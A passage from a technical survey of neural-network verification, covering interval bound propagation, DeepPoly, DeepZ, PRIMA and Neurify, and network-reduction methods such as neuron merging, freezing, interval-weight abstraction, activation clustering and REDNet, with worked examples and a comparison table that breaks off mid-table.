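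An activation function g that never decreases, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, turns the interval [l, u] into [g(l), g(u)]. Convolutional layers need no separate rule because they are linear.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs two matrix multiplications per linear layer, while running the network normally needs one, so IBP takes about as much computation as two normal runs. Working directly with the lower and upper bounds would take four multiplications per layer.

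IBP's weakness is that it does not track how neurons depend on one another. In the running example, x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x), and y = h₁ − h₂. IBP gives both neurons the interval [0, 1] and therefore gives y the interval [−1, 1]. The value y = 1 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 for the same x, which is impossible, but IBP cannot rule it out because it keeps only each neuron's interval and not their shared dependence on x.

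Splitting the input range tightens IBP's bounds only slowly. For x between 0 and 1, both neurons are stable, but IBP still returns [−1, 1]. On any piece of width w in the positive half, it returns [−w, w], so it needs pieces no wider than 0.25 to rule out y > 0.25. IBP can therefore lose precision in linear layers even when no neurons are unstable.

Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss by combining the last layer with the property. To check whether a 4 can outscore a 9, they subtract one score's weights from the other's before they compute any interval. If a hidden neuron has weight 2 in one score and 1.9 in the other, only the difference of 0.1 affects the result. This doesn't help in the running example, where the last layer already includes the subtraction.

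### Training networks to suit IBP

IBP is cheap enough to use during training, and this was the main subject of Gowal and colleagues' 2018 study. For each training image, they compute a set of worst-case scores, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. The training loss is

L = κ ℓ(actual scores) + (1 − κ) ℓ(worst-case scores),

where ℓ is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct class too low a probability. Training begins with κ = 1 and no allowed change to the image. Over time κ falls to 1/2 and the allowed change ε rises to its target. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase in ε necessary.

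The measure of success was the verified error rate, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the verifier cannot prove robustness. The table compares the rates from IBP alone and from a much slower mixed-integer solver, on networks trained with IBP.

| Images and allowed change | IBP alone | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
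| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

In most of these cases IBP proves nearly as much as the solver. Training with IBP greatly improved on the best earlier verified error rates, which were 19.32% for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 78.22% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It was also fast, taking 3.5 seconds per pass through the MNIST training images for a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a competing method of verified training. The competing method did better on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

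IBP training lowers accuracy. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, ordinary training gave an error rate of 48.84% on unaltered images, while IBP training gave 84.04%. The verified error rate of the IBP network was 93.87% for changes of up to 1/255. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have an error rate of 99.9%, since there are 1,000 classes.

The close match in the table depends on the training. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that IBP's bounds are often loose on arbitrary networks. IBP's performance on a reduced network therefore depends on the network's weights as well as its size.

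### What the interval approximation theorem guarantees

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any δ > 0, there is a network whose IBP bounds on every box of inputs in the region are within δ of the smallest and largest values of f on that box. When the box is a single point, this reduces to the classical theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

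An earlier proof covered only ReLU networks, but the 2020 theorem covers every activation function that can be used to build a rising curve that levels off on both sides. Sigmoid already has this shape, and ReLU can produce it as ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Steep versions of such curves are almost step functions, and the theorem's proof combines many of them to approximate f.

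The theorem does not show that IBP is precise on an already trained network. In the running example, the output is always 0, so a network whose output weights are all 0 computes the same function. IBP gives exactly 0 for that network but [−1, 1] for the original. Merging h₁ and h₂ also gives an exact result, because the merged neuron has output weight 1 − 1 = 0. A reduction can therefore tighten a bound as well as save time, though this case is unusually favourable.

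The theorem also does not offer a practical way to build the network, because the size of the construction grows exponentially with the size of the function's domain. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists, even when starting from a network that is already robust.

### DeepPoly keeps linear formulas

DeepPoly, the best-known method in ERAN, preserves some of the dependence that IBP loses. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives each neuron numeric lower and upper bounds, as well as lower and upper bounds that are linear formulas in terms of earlier neurons. For a neuron in a linear layer, both formulas are the exact weighted sum.

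DeepPoly computes numerical limits by back-substitution. To find an upper limit on a formula, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by that neuron's upper formula, and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower formula. It repeats this one layer at a time until only the network's inputs remain, then inserts their limits. To find a lower limit, it swaps the roles of upper and lower.

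Singh and colleagues' example network has two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden layers and two outputs, p = a + b + 1 and q = b, where a and b are neurons in the last hidden layer. DeepPoly finds that p lies between 1 and 5.5 and q between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so comparing them can't prove that p is always larger than q. Subtracting the formulas gives p − q = a + 1, because b cancels. Since a lies between 0 and 3, p − q lies between 1 and 4, so p is always larger.

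Stable ReLUs keep exact formulas. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output d, DeepPoly uses the upper edge of Planet's triangle,

d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and one of the two lower edges, either d ≥ 0 or d ≥ z. It picks the edge that leaves the smaller area, which is d ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and d ≥ z otherwise. Keeping both edges would be more precise but would multiply the formulas: a sum with p positive coefficients could produce 2ᵖ lower bounds after one substitution.

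*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) points out that DeepPoly approximates a ReLU network only at unstable neurons. DeepPoly differs from IBP in this respect.

In the running example, l = −1 and u = 1. The two areas are equal, and DeepPoly then uses d ≥ 0, so each hidden neuron satisfies

0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

For the upper limit on y, back-substitution replaces h₁ with its upper formula and h₂ with its lower one. This gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which is 1 at x = 1. The lower limit is −1 by the same reasoning, so DeepPoly does no better than IBP here. Using the other lower formula, h₂ ≥ x, would not help either, because it gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − x, which is 1 at x = −1.

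Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, and DeepPoly encloses them between two lines. If the curve bends in only one direction between l and u, one of these lines is the chord that joins its ends. Each remaining line passes through an end of the curve with slope

λ′ = min(g′(l), g′(u)),

the smaller of the slopes at the two ends. For a sigmoid on [−1, 1], λ′ is about 0.197. The lower line starts at the left end of the curve and the upper line finishes at the right end. At z = 0 they allow values from about 0.466 to 0.534, and the true value is 0.5.

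For a MaxPool node, DeepPoly checks whether one input is always the largest. If so, the output equals that input. Otherwise, the lower formula is the input with the highest lower limit, and the upper bound is a constant equal to the highest upper limit of any input.

Back-substitution is the slowest step. For one neuron, the time grows with the number of layers and with the square of the widest layer's size. Stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the numbers stored there saves time but loosens the bound. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, a version for graphics processors that is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks. DeepPoly remains in wide use, according to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025).

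Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to stay sound despite floating-point rounding. It stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up.

DeepPoly's input region is a box, with one interval per pixel. Singh and colleagues extended DeepPoly to rotated images by covering the possible rotations with many boxes. They proved that a network recognizes one image of a 3 after any change of up to 0.001 per pixel followed by any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. The proof used 220 boxes and took about eight minutes. It failed with a single box around all the rotations, because that box contained too many other images.

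### How DeepZ and PRIMA differ from DeepPoly

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ a year before DeepPoly. DeepZ represents each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The set of values this describes is a zonotope. The shared unknowns record which neurons vary together, so DeepZ can work forward through the network without back-substitution. Each unstable ReLU adds a new unknown.

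In the running example, x is itself an unknown e₁, and DeepZ obtains

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, h₂ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃.

The difference is y = 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The part that both neurons share has cancelled.

DeepPoly usually proves more robustness properties than DeepZ. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,810 hidden neurons and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of them and DeepZ proved 46%. The gap was much wider on a tanh network at ε = 0.015, where DeepPoly proved 94% and DeepZ proved 1%. DeepZ was faster on convolutional networks, where each neuron depends on only a few others. On a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, both proved 97%, but DeepZ took 5 seconds on average and DeepPoly took 50.

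DeepZ and DeepPoly approximate each activation separately. *PRIMA* (2021) computes linear constraints on several neurons together, which can tighten the bounds. In the running example, the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of x, h₁ and h₂ lies in the plane h₁ = h₂, so it allows only y = 0. PRIMA computes approximations of such sets and can handle any nonlinear activation function. It proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks.

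### Neurify combines parallel lines with a search

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that Neurify directly extends an earlier tool, ReluVal. Both tools give each neuron a symbolic interval, which is a pair of linear formulas that bound the neuron's value from below and above in terms of the network's inputs. The two formulas are identical and exact as long as every ReLU is stable.

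ReluVal discards the formulas at an unstable neuron and keeps only the interval [0, u], which loses the connection to the inputs. Neurify replaces the ReLU with two parallel lines. If the neuron's input z has an exact formula and lies between l and u, then

(u/(u − l)) z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u/(u − l)) (z − l).

Neurify's upper line is the upper edge of Planet's triangle, and its lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. Neither line is further than −ul/(u − l) from the true value, and Wang and colleagues proved that no other linear bound has a smaller maximum error. DeepPoly instead minimizes the area between the two lines, so it chooses a different lower line. In deeper layers, where a neuron's lower and upper formulas may already differ, Neurify relaxes each one separately.

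For the running example, the lines are

0.5x ≤ h ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

The upper limit on y is 0.5x + 0.5 − 0.5x = 0.5. The x terms cancel because the lines are parallel, and the full range is [−0.5, 0.5]. This is half as wide as the range from IBP or DeepPoly, but it still does not rule out y > 0.25.

Neurify now begins its search, which Wang and colleagues call directed constraint refinement:

1. It ranks the unstable neurons by how strongly their inputs affect the network's output, using the gradient, and takes the most influential one.
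2. It creates two cases, one in which the neuron's input is positive and one in which it is not. The neuron is linear in each case and needs no approximation.
3. A linear solver looks for a violation in both cases. If neither contains one, the property holds.
4. If the solver finds a possible violation, Neurify runs the network on that input. A real violation ends the search. Otherwise Neurify splits the next neuron.

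In the running example, splitting on h₁ gives h₁ = x when x > 0. If h₂ keeps its old bounding lines, y can still be as high as x − 0.5x, which is 0.5 at x = 1. Running the network at x = 1 gives y = 0, so this violation is spurious. After a split on h₂, both neurons are exact and y is 0 in every reachable case, so the answer is UNSAT.

Wang and colleagues proved that no approximation remains once Neurify has split every unstable neuron. The search is therefore complete for ReLU networks in principle, but Neurify often reaches its time limit before the search finishes.

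Tests by Wang and colleagues on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs show how much the search adds. The tests used 100 images at each of several limits on the change in pixel brightness.

| Allowed change in brightness levels | Timeouts with bounds alone | Timeouts with bounds and search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

Timeouts fall again at a limit of 25 because real violations are then common and easier to find. At that limit, Neurify proved none of the images robust and found counterexamples for 55. As with Planet's MNIST queries, the hardest cases involve medium-sized changes.

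Splitting on neurons also suits networks with many inputs, where ReluVal's method of splitting the input region fails. One of Wang and colleagues' networks detects malicious Android apps from 545,334 input features but has only 100 hidden neurons. Neurify settled 479 of 500 queries about it within an hour each.

### Neurify's original speed comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared Neurify with Reluplex and ReluVal on the ten ACAS Xu properties from Katz and colleagues' study and on five others. The table shows six of the original ten, numbered as in the previous section.

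| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify | Reluplex time ÷ Neurify time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 123 hours | 4.1 hours | 7.6 minutes | over 967 |
| 2 | 34 hours | 33 hours | 4.6 hours | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3.9 hours | 7.4 minutes | 55 seconds | 255 |
| 6 | 61 hours | 47 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 148,872 |
| 7 | over 24 hours | 2.6 hours | 9.4 minutes | over 153 |
| 9 | 32 hours | 4.3 hours | 15 minutes | 126 |

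Neurify was faster than Reluplex on all fifteen properties and faster than ReluVal on fourteen. It also settled property 7, on which Reluplex timed out. The speed-ups vary too much to summarize in one number. The introduction to Wang and colleagues' paper gives 5,000 times as the average speed-up over Reluplex, a later section gives the same figure as the maximum, and several individual speed-ups are higher.

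Reluplex's time for property 2 is too low, because a rounding bug produced spurious counterexamples on two safe networks and ended those runs early. Neurify solves its subproblems in parallel, and the test server had eight processor cores, so the comparison of times reflects parallelism as well as the choice of algorithm.

The MNIST tests measure the effects of Neurify's two main changes separately. With the parallel lines, ReluVal settled 15% more cases on average. Splitting on neurons instead of inputs then let it settle up to 65% more.

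### Why the running example does not rank the methods

Neurify and DeepZ give the narrowest range for y because the example subtracts one of two identical neurons from the other, which lets the parallel lines cancel. Other methods can give tighter bounds on other networks. If the output were −h₁ alone, IBP and DeepPoly would correctly find that it never exceeds 0. Neurify would give an upper bound of 0.5, because its lower line for h₁ falls to −0.5 at x = −1, even though a ReLU is never negative. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* also notes that Neurify's range for a neuron does not always lie inside ReluVal's.

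Singh and colleagues' two-output example also reverses the order. DeepPoly proved that p − q is at least 1. Neurify's rules give p ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1 and q ≤ x₂ + 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs. So p − q is at least 0.5x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1.5, and Neurify would have to split. The shared neuron b no longer cancels because Neurify has already replaced it with different formulas in the bounds for p and q.

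Whether DeepZ or DeepPoly proves more properties can also depend on the input region. On the convolutional network with 34,688 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved 79% of the properties at ε = 0.2 and DeepPoly proved 78%. At ε = 0.3, DeepZ proved 37% and DeepPoly proved 43%.

### What each of the six verifiers accepts

Researchers could not test some verifiers on an original network because of its layer types. Shriver and colleagues could not run Reluplex on DAVE-2, which has convolutional layers, or ERAN's DeepPoly on DroNet. Differences in how the tools express properties are easier to overcome. The DNNV front end, described in *DNNV* (2021), translates a general property into an equivalent set of queries that the chosen verifier supports.

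The table below describes the versions from the time of the early reduction studies and lists later extensions in the last column. "Sound" and "complete" describe the algorithms in exact arithmetic.

| Verifier | Kind | Sound | Complete | Activations | Layers | Input and output conditions | Later extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | exact | yes | yes | ReLU | fully connected | linear inequalities on inputs and outputs | Marabou began as a new implementation; *Conv-Reluplex* adds convolutional layers |
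| Planet | exact | yes | yes | ReLU, MaxPool | fully connected, convolutional | linear inequalities, which may combine inputs and outputs | – |
| Marabou | exact | yes | yes | ReLU, Max | fully connected, convolutional | linear inequalities on inputs and outputs | version 2.0: eight piecewise-linear types and four others, for which it is not complete; residual connections; "or" conditions |
| Neurify | bounds, then search | yes | yes, if it splits every unstable neuron | ReLU | fully connected, convolutional | an interval per input, limits on the total change, brightness or contrast; comparisons between outputs or a range for one output | – |
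| ERAN (DeepPoly) | bounds | yes, also with rounding | no | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, MaxPool | fully connected, convolutional | an interval per input; linear comparisons between outputs | PRIMA for any nonlinear activation; GPUPoly for graphics processors |
| IBP | bounds | yes | no | any that never decreases | fully connected, convolutional | an interval per input; a linear inequality on the outputs | available as a bounding method in Marabou 2.0 |

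## When a proof on the reduced network also holds for the original

A verifier checks only the network it receives. If that network is reduced, a separate proof must relate its outputs to the original's. Researchers have proposed such proofs for several reduction methods. The proofs differ in which verification results also hold for the original, whether they cover all inputs or only one region, and what they require of the verifier.

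### Merging neurons with the same effect on the output

Elboher and colleagues consider networks with one output y and properties of the form y ≤ c. They want to merge neurons so that y never decreases. This is impossible for arbitrary pairs, because increasing one neuron's value may raise y while increasing another's lowers it, so they first rewrite the network to give each hidden neuron a single, known direction of effect on y.

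The rewriting starts at the output and works backward. It replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies that have the same incoming weights, and therefore the same value, and divides the outgoing weights among them. A "pos" copy keeps only positive outgoing weights and a "neg" copy only negative ones. Each copy is also either "inc", if raising its value raises y, or "dec", if lowering its value raises y. For example, a copy that feeds only inc neurons is inc if it is pos and dec if it is neg. The rewritten network computes the same function with at most four times as many hidden neurons, or up to 1,200 for an ACAS Xu network.

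Two neurons in the same layer and class can then merge into one. Each outgoing weight of the new neuron is the sum of the two old weights. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two old weights if the neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.

Suppose two neurons that are pos and inc have values a and b, and feed some neuron in the next layer with weights p and q. The merged neuron has the larger incoming weights, and the values it receives from the previous layer are not negative because they come from ReLUs. Its value t is therefore at least a and at least b, so

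(p + q)t ≥ pa + qb.

The neuron in the next layer is also inc, so this increase can only raise y. The same argument, with some signs reversed, covers the other three classes.

In Elboher and colleagues' example, two of three neurons have already been merged and the output is 8 ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4 ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂). Merging the remaining pair gives 12 ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this merge raises the output from 40 to 48. If merging continues as far as possible, each hidden layer has at most four neurons, so an ACAS Xu network shrinks to at most 24 hidden neurons.

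The inequality depends on non-negative values in the previous layer, and a network's inputs can be negative. For example, merging the two neurons in y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x) gives 2 ReLU(x), which lowers the output at x = −1 from 2 to 0. Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for every input, although they assume non-negative values when explaining their example. Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, note that the method cannot handle negative inputs and describe a fix that adds a layer with two ReLUs per input. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), this layer makes every value non-negative without changing the function the network computes. It adds many neurons to an image classifier. Bounded inputs can instead be rescaled to be non-negative, or the first hidden layer can be left unmerged.

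### The refinement loop

The merged network R satisfies R(x) ≥ N(x), where N is the original. Elboher and colleagues use it in a CEGAR loop:

1. Merge neurons to build R.
2. Run the back-end verifier on R. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds for N and the loop ends.
3. If the answer is SAT, run N on the counterexample. If N violates the property too, the answer for N is SAT and the loop ends.
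4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Split a neuron of N off from the group it was merged into, and return to step 2.

The loop always terminates if the back-end verifier does. Merging happens only in step 1, and each refinement undoes part of it. After finitely many refinements nothing remains merged, so R computes the same function as N and cannot produce a spurious counterexample. R is then as large as the rewritten network, which may be four times the size of the original.

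To choose which neuron to split off, Elboher and colleagues compare N and R on the spurious counterexample. For each original neuron, they multiply the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, then pick the neuron with the largest product. In the example above, the three original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the merged neuron has value 4. The products are 9, 0 and 4, so the first neuron is split off. One split may not be enough to remove the counterexample.

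Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) point out in *Abstraction and Refinement* that the order of merging also matters for merges in neighbouring layers. Suppose v₁ feeds v₃ and v₄ with weights 1 and 2, v₂ feeds them with weights 2 and 1, and all four are inc. Merging v₁ and v₂ first gives a weight of 3 to each of v₃ and v₄, and merging v₃ and v₄ then leaves a single weight of 3. Merging v₃ and v₄ first gives a weight of 2 from each of v₁ and v₂, and merging v₁ and v₂ then adds these to make 4. Both networks over-approximate the original. However, if a refinement of the first network splits v₁ and v₂ but keeps v₃ and v₄ merged, the two weights of 2 can give a higher output than the single weight of 3. Elboher and colleagues' result that every refinement tightens the network therefore depends on the order of merging, although soundness does not.

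### Freezing a neuron at one of its bounds

Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, uses the same loop with two changes. First, it needs only the classes inc and dec. An inc copy keeps the positive weights to inc neurons and the negative weights to dec neurons, since both raise the output when the copy's value rises. The rewritten network is therefore at most twice the size of the original, instead of four times.

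The second change, which Liu and colleagues call Freeze, is an alternative to merging. It replaces an inc neuron with its upper bound over the input region, or a dec neuron with its lower bound. The neuron is then constant, so NARv can add its contribution to the next layer's biases and delete the neuron. As with merging, the output can only rise, but this is guaranteed only in the region for which the bounds hold.

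Freezing can be much more accurate. Liu and colleagues' example amounts to

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2), y = 2v₁ + v₂.

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, v₁ is 1, v₂ is 3 and y is 5. Merging takes the larger of each pair of weights and biases, which gives y = 3 ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2), or 15. If v₁ lies between 0 and 2, freezing it at 2 gives y = 4 + v₂, or 7. Merging overestimates y by more here because the two neurons have very different weights.

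NARv first picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value, taken as the midpoint of its bounds. It then estimates how much accuracy would be lost by freezing this neuron or by merging it with each of the other neurons of the same class in its layer, and chooses the option with the smallest estimated loss.

Merging and freezing change the values of neurons in later layers, so bounds computed on the original network may no longer hold there. Recomputing the bounds after every step would be slow. Liu and colleagues proved that recomputing them is unnecessary, because any mixture of the two operations gives the same network as a sequence that does all the freezing first, from the last layer to the first. In that order, each original bound is still valid when NARv uses it. During refinement, NARv tracks the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only if no remaining step depends on it.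 Under this rule, each refined network lies between the original and the previous over-approximation.

Neither method helps with the running example, y = h₁ − h₂ with h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x). Since y increases with h₁ and decreases with h₂, h₁ is inc and h₂ is dec, so they cannot be merged even though they are identical. NARv could freeze h₂ at its lower bound of 0, but then y = h₁, which reaches 1 at x = 1. The original network outputs 0 there, so the counterexample is spurious and refinement restores h₂.

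### Networks with intervals for weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge neurons without sorting them into classes. Each weight and bias in their reduced network is an interval. A computation may use any number from each interval, so one input has a set of possible outputs.

For the reduction to be sound, the range from the smallest to the largest of the weights being merged must be multiplied by the number of neurons merged at the sending end. For example, the weights 7, 8, 10 and 11 between two merged pairs become 2 × [7, 11] = [14, 22]. Without the multiplication, a merged neuron that stands for two neurons contributes only as much as one. In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's counterexample, the original network outputs 2 for the input 1, but the network merged this way outputs only 1.

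This factor is enough because of how averages work. Two neurons with values a and b and outgoing weights p and q contribute pa + qb, which can be written as

2 × (a + b)/2 × w, where w = (pa + qb)/(a + b).

The merged neuron can take the average value (a + b)/2, and w lies between p and q because a and b are not negative. (If both are 0, the contribution is 0 for any w.) Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal extend this argument to all the layers and prove that every output the original network produces is among the reduced network's possible outputs for the same input. An UNSAT answer on the reduced network therefore also holds for the original, for any number of outputs and for both lower and upper limits.

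The intervals can be very wide when merged neurons have outgoing weights of opposite sign. In the running example, the merged neuron's outgoing weight lies in 2 × [−1, 1], so at x = 1 the output can range from −2 to 2. IBP on the original network gives [−1, 1].

Ordinary verifiers cannot handle these networks because they require each weight to be a fixed number. If both a weight and a neuron's value can vary, their product is not linear. But if the neuron's value v is never negative, the product lies between the lowest weight times v and the highest weight times v, and both bounds are linear in v. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal adapted a mixed-integer encoding to interval weights, and they expect that Reluplex could be extended in a similar way.

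In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) generalize the construction by letting a layer's weights be any set of matrices that a chosen kind of shape, such as intervals or octagons, can describe. Intervals limit each weight separately, whereas octagons can also limit the sum or difference of two weights, which excludes some combinations that intervals allow. Sotoudeh and Thakur also prove which activation functions make the construction sound.

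Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, shows why such conditions are necessary. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, the constant is 0.5, two hidden neurons have the values 1 and −0.5, and two of the outputs are 0.5 and −0.5. After the hidden neurons are merged, both outputs are the merged neuron's value times a weight that is never negative, so they cannot have opposite signs and the reduced network cannot produce the true output. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe changes to the algorithm that restore soundness for common activation functions of this kind.

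Manino and colleagues' own method, GINNACER, also produces an interval for each output, but the interval has zero width at one chosen input, such as the image at the centre of a robustness query. It first rewrites every neuron that is active at that input using the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so that every ReLU outputs 0 there. It then merges ReLUs only if the merged one also outputs 0 there. The interval contains the original network's output at every input, though it may be wide far from the chosen one.

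### Intervals in the biases only

Another construction keeps the weights as ordinary numbers. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, group neurons whose values have similar bounds over the input region, remove each group, and add the range of its possible contributions to the next layer's biases. For example, if a removed neuron's value lies between 0.09 and 0.11 and its outgoing weight is −5, the next bias gains the interval [−0.55, −0.45]. Because the bounds hold over the whole region, the reduced network's possible outputs include the original output for every input in it.

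*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) describes two ways to pass a network with interval biases to Marabou. The first replaces the equation for a neuron's weighted sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the bias interval. The second adds an input variable for each interval bias, limits it to the interval and connects it directly to the neuron.

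The same paper proposes a complete certificate for the original network, which would have two parts. The first would prove that UNSAT on the reduced network implies UNSAT on the original, and the second would prove that the query on the reduced network is UNSAT. Marabou can already produce the second part. To verify the first, a checker would recompute the merged weights and intervals layer by layer. The tool had been designed but not yet implemented or tested.

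### Clustering neurons by their activations

DeepAbstract, by Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), groups neurons within each layer that have similar activations on a set of sample inputs. It forms the groups by k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups of near neighbours. In each group, it keeps the neuron closest to the centre, called the representative, and deletes the others. The representative keeps its incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become the sums of the group's outgoing weights. DeepAbstract searches for a number of groups in each layer that keeps the reduced network's accuracy above a chosen threshold.

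The reduced network is an ordinary network with the same output neurons as the original. If the merged neurons always have equal values, the reduction is exact. This is true of h₁ and h₂ in the running example, and after they are merged, even IBP finds that y is 0.

In most networks the merged neurons are only similar, so the guarantee needs an error term. Ashok and colleagues let ε be the distance between a neuron's list of activations and its representative's. They run DeepPoly on the reduced network and widen its bounds layer by layer. The widened upper limit for a hidden layer is

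û = max(0, W₊(û′ + ε′) + W₋(l̂′ − ε′) + b),

where W₊ and W₋ contain the positive and negative weights of the reduced network, b is the bias, and û′, l̂′ and ε′ are the widened limits and errors of the previous layer. The output layer omits the maximum with 0. According to their theorem, the widened range contains the range that DeepPoly would have found on the original network for every perturbed input.

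The proof has a gap because it requires ε to cover the difference between two neurons for every input in the region, but the definition measures ε only on the samples. One example is the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x) for x between −1 and 1, with x = 0 as the only sample. Both neurons output 0 there, so ε = 0 and they form one group. If ReLU(x) is the representative, the reduced network is y = 2 ReLU(x) and the widened upper limit is 2, but the original network outputs 4 at x = 1. A sample at x = 1 would have exposed the difference, but no finite sample can do this for every network and region.

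Measuring ε over the whole region would not fully repair the theorem, because the proof also treats the positive part of a sum of weights as the sum of their positive parts, which is false for weights of opposite sign. Suppose y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.5x) on the same region. The two neurons differ by up to 0.5, but their outgoing weights add to 0, so the formula multiplies ε by 0 and gives an upper limit of 0. The true output at x = 1 is 0.5.

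A sound version for one layer would multiply each deleted neuron's largest difference from its representative by the absolute value of its own outgoing weight, and add the results. This gives the correct limits of 4 and 0.5 in the two examples. The largest differences would have to come from bounds on the original network over the whole region, and computing those bounds would use up some of the time the reduction saves. As published, the theorem does not turn a DeepPoly result on the reduced network into a proof about the original.

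*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023), which shares two authors with the earlier DeepAbstract paper, is more cautious about what samples can establish. It distinguishes reductions based on weights, which can have guarantees for all inputs, from reductions based on activations, which follow the original network more closely on typical data but have an error that is harder to analyse. The paper's own error bound applies only to the inputs in the sample. In its experiments, the error on new data was mostly smaller than on the sample, which is encouraging but does not prove that the bound holds for other inputs.

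Chau and colleagues also replace a neuron with a weighted combination of several others, which captures relations that clustering misses. Since ReLU(3x) = 3 ReLU(x), the first of the two networks above reduces exactly to y = 4 ReLU(x). The method can find the factor of 3 from any positive sample, but not from x = 0, where every factor fits.

### Removing stable neurons exactly

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) presents REDNet, a tool that removes only neurons that are stable over the input region. REDNet finds these neurons with CROWN, a bound propagation method. It deletes the inactive ones and replaces the active ones with linear functions of the previous layer.

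One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1, five ReLUs and two outputs. One ReLU is always inactive, three are always active, and the fifth, here called h, is unstable. Removing the four stable neurons gives

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − h, y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + h.

The outputs now depend directly on the inputs as well as on h, and many verifiers do not support connections that skip a layer. REDNet therefore passes the linear parts through two new ReLUs. The expression 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The expression x₁ − x₂ + 1 can fall to −1, so REDNet adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts 1 afterwards. The hidden layer now has three neurons instead of five.

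In general, this step replaces all the always-active neurons in a layer with one new neuron for each neuron in the next layer. REDNet works from the last hidden layer to the first, so that when it reduces a layer, the next one is already small. It also rewrites convolutional layers and residual connections as ordinary linear and ReLU layers, and saves the result in ONNX format.

Zhong and colleagues proved that the two networks give the same output for every input in the region, so both UNSAT and SAT results on the reduced network also hold for the original, and no refinement loop is needed. The guarantee holds only for that region, so a query about a different region needs a new reduced network. Finding every stable neuron is NP-hard, but missing some only leaves the reduced network larger than necessary.

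The bounds must not rely on extra assumptions. Planet, for example, tightens its bounds by assuming that the property is violated. A neuron that is stable under this assumption may be unstable over the whole region, and removing it could change the network's output. Zhong and colleagues exclude such bounds.

REDNet leaves the running example unchanged, because neither neuron is stable on [−1, 1]. If a verifier first splits the region at 0, both neurons are active on one side and inactive on the other. REDNet then reduces the network to y = 0 on each side. IBP is exact on these reduced networks, but it stays loose on the original network even after the split.

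### What each construction needs from the verifier

The constructions differ in their other requirements, but they all need a sound back-end verifier, because a false UNSAT on the reduced network becomes a false UNSAT on the original.

| Construction | What carries over to the original | Reduced network | Suitable verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging in four classes | UNSAT | ReLU network with one output | all six for proofs; Reluplex, Planet, Marabou or Neurify for the full loop |
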